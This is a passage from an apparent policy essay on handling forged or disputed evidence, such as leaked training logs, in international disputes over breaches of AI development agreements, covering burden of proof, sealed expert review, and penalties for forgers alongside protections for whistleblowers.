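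On 15 October the committee heard from the companies whose tools can make such fakes. Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so nobody can check all content in one place. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said recent models' output takes little time or money to make and that people cannot tell it from authentic material.

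Both companies have some stake in this view, since it moves responsibility from AI developers to courts, and both speakers work on provenance labels, the main alternative to detection. Anderson's forecast may be too pessimistic about images, where detectors still catch many fakes, but it is probably right about plain text such as logs and chats. Her point about watermarks is becoming less true as OpenAI and others adopt Google's watermark. The practical conclusion for an adjudicator is to put more effort into tracing where a file came from and less into examining its appearance.

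A related draft, rule 707, would ordinarily require an expert to explain AI output that a party offers as evidence. Because AI detectors are often wrong, that would be a sensible condition for accepting their results. But neither draft is close to becoming law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

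Other lawyers have proposed different tests. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would let an objection proceed on a "specific, articulable basis", which seems easier to meet than the committee's first step. Under a version by Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, as described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the party offering a suspect item could defend it with metadata, custody records or expert testimony. Delfino (2025), a law professor, wants the judge rather than the jury to decide authenticity. States judging a breach have no jury, but they could copy her idea by having one panel rule on the document's authenticity before another decides whether a breach occurred. The second panel would then never read a memo the first had found forged.

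### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. International courts normally place it on whoever asserts a fact, and that rule should also apply here. If the accused had to disprove the claim, a state could put a rival to great expense with a forged memo that took minutes to make. An innocent laboratory would also struggle to prove that a secret run never took place, because it can show what its known chips did but not that it has no others.

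The argument against making the accuser prove that a leak is authentic is that the laboratory holds nearly all the evidence. A whistleblower may have one photograph of a log, while the laboratory has the log itself, the backups and the names of everyone who opened it. If the accuser had the burden of proof, a company could defeat almost every true leak by refusing to cooperate, which would protect the best-organised violators most.

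The International Court of Justice has heard cases in which one side held evidence the other needed. Britain could not easily prove who had laid the mines in the Corfu Channel because Albania controlled its own waters. The court refused to shift the burden of proof for that reason, but it allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. In *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, it again left the burden on the party making the claim but expected the other side to supply evidence it held.

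An adjudicator could divide the work similarly. The accuser would first explain where the leak came from and identify at least one detail that outside records could check. The laboratory would then have to give neutral experts the matching originals. The accuser would still have to prove the breach, so a doubtful case would end without sanctions. When the leak comes from a lone whistleblower, the adjudicator's own staff should do the accuser's part, because a person in hiding can't subpoena records from, for example, an electricity company.

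How much to infer from a laboratory's refusal to produce records is hard to settle. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. American federal courts presume that lost electronic records were damaging only if a party destroyed them on purpose. This caution is right where producing a record would itself do serious harm, so the weight of a refusal as evidence depends on whether the laboratory had a safe way to comply.

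Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a laboratory has breached an agreement. If laboratories had to give their logs to a rival state, perhaps 90 per cent of guilty ones and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance of a breach only to 39 per cent. If neutral experts could read the logs confidentially instead, perhaps 80 per cent of guilty laboratories and 10 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, and a refusal would raise the chance of a breach to 77 per cent. That would justify an inspection, but not a finding of breach.

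### Sealed review

Sealed review makes a false allegation much less useful for learning a laboratory's secrets through a forced inspection. The accuser never sees the logs, because experts read the originals in a secure room and report only their answers to agreed questions, such as whether any run in March exceeded the limit.

American patent lawyers use a similar arrangement for software. One company's outside experts read the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection, and the court limits how many pages they may print. In a breach case, the adjudicator would own the computer, keep the experts' notes and bar the experts for some years from working for either side's AI companies. If the laboratory had lodged hashes of its logs before the dispute, the experts could also confirm that it had not rewritten the logs since.

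Even short answers can reveal secrets. If a state can repeatedly ask whether a run exceeded a given figure, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The adjudicator should therefore fix the questions before the review starts, tie each one to the agreed limit, and refuse to hear a series of similar allegations from the same accuser.

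States tried to discourage false allegations when they wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can ask for a surprise inspection of a site in another member's territory. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop, by a three-quarters vote, a request it considers frivolous or abusive. It can also consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. Inspectors must respect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the host can cover equipment and put away papers. The accuser may send an observer only if the host agrees.

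No state used this procedure in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and invite an accusation in return. Strong safeguards against abuse may therefore discourage justified requests as well. States might be more willing to request a sealed review of documents because it is less dramatic than sending inspectors to a site.

Secret review by jointly chosen experts has drawbacks. The two sides could spend months agreeing on experts while a dangerous model remains in use, so they should choose a standing list before any dispute. The public would have to accept a finding whose evidence it can't read. The experts would also be a new target for spies and could be bribed or hacked.

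### Penalties for forgers and protection for whistleblowers

A state loses little by submitting a forgery if it can withdraw it without penalty once it is exposed. Suppose a forged log has a 20 per cent chance of success, and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of proving that the state knew it was false. The penalty would have to be at least twice as large as the prize to remove the expected gain from forgery. States are unlikely to agree to a penalty that large when the prize is, for example, a freeze on a rival's AI development.

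Some tribunals punish false evidence. At the International Criminal Court, a party that knowingly presents false or forged evidence can face a fine or up to five years in prison. When a Polish company, Europe Cement, brought a claim against Turkey over shares it said it owned, another tribunal ordered it to produce the original share documents. The company did not produce them, and in 2009 the tribunal dismissed the claim and made the company pay Turkey's costs.

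States are harder to punish, because an intelligence service can always say that a dealer deceived it. The adjudicator could address this by requiring any government that submits a document to sign a statement of how it obtained the document, what it changed and what doubts its own analysts had raised. Investigators could often disprove such a statement without showing who forged the document. Under this rule, when the United States gave inspectors the Niger letters, it would have had to tell them that a State Department analyst thought the uranium agreement described in them was a hoax.

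Possible penalties include paying the other side's costs, temporarily losing the right to request inspections, and having later evidence from the same service discounted unless an outsider confirms it. A government that withdraws a document quickly should face a lighter penalty only if it also explains where the document came from. Qatar withdrew its forged papers without identifying the sellers, so nobody could trace other forgeries from the same workshop.

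Lawyers can face sanctions for baseless denials too. Mitchell notes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that American professional rules already forbid lawyers to raise issues that have no basis in fact, which should cover a frivolous deepfake defence. A company that knowingly disowns a genuine memo before an adjudicator should face the same penalty as an accuser who knowingly submits a false one. Without that penalty, the company would risk nothing by trying to benefit from the "liar's dividend", the chance to escape blame by dismissing real evidence as fake.

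An engineer who passes on a forgery in good faith needs different treatment from the forger. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, even if they were wrong. It also requires penalties for those who knowingly report false information. A breach procedure could copy both rules. The engineer should keep legal protection and, where possible, their job, while investigators look for whoever planted the document.

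A whistleblower who changes a document for an innocent reason, such as removing colleagues' names, should be able to tell the adjudicator without penalty. The intake form could include a question about changes, since a frightened person may not think to mention them. If the agreement provides for rewards, the adjudicator should pay them only after outside records support the allegation. That would make forgery less profitable, but a genuine whistleblower who has lost their salary might wait a year or more for the money. The agreement should therefore cover legal fees and living costs in the meantime.
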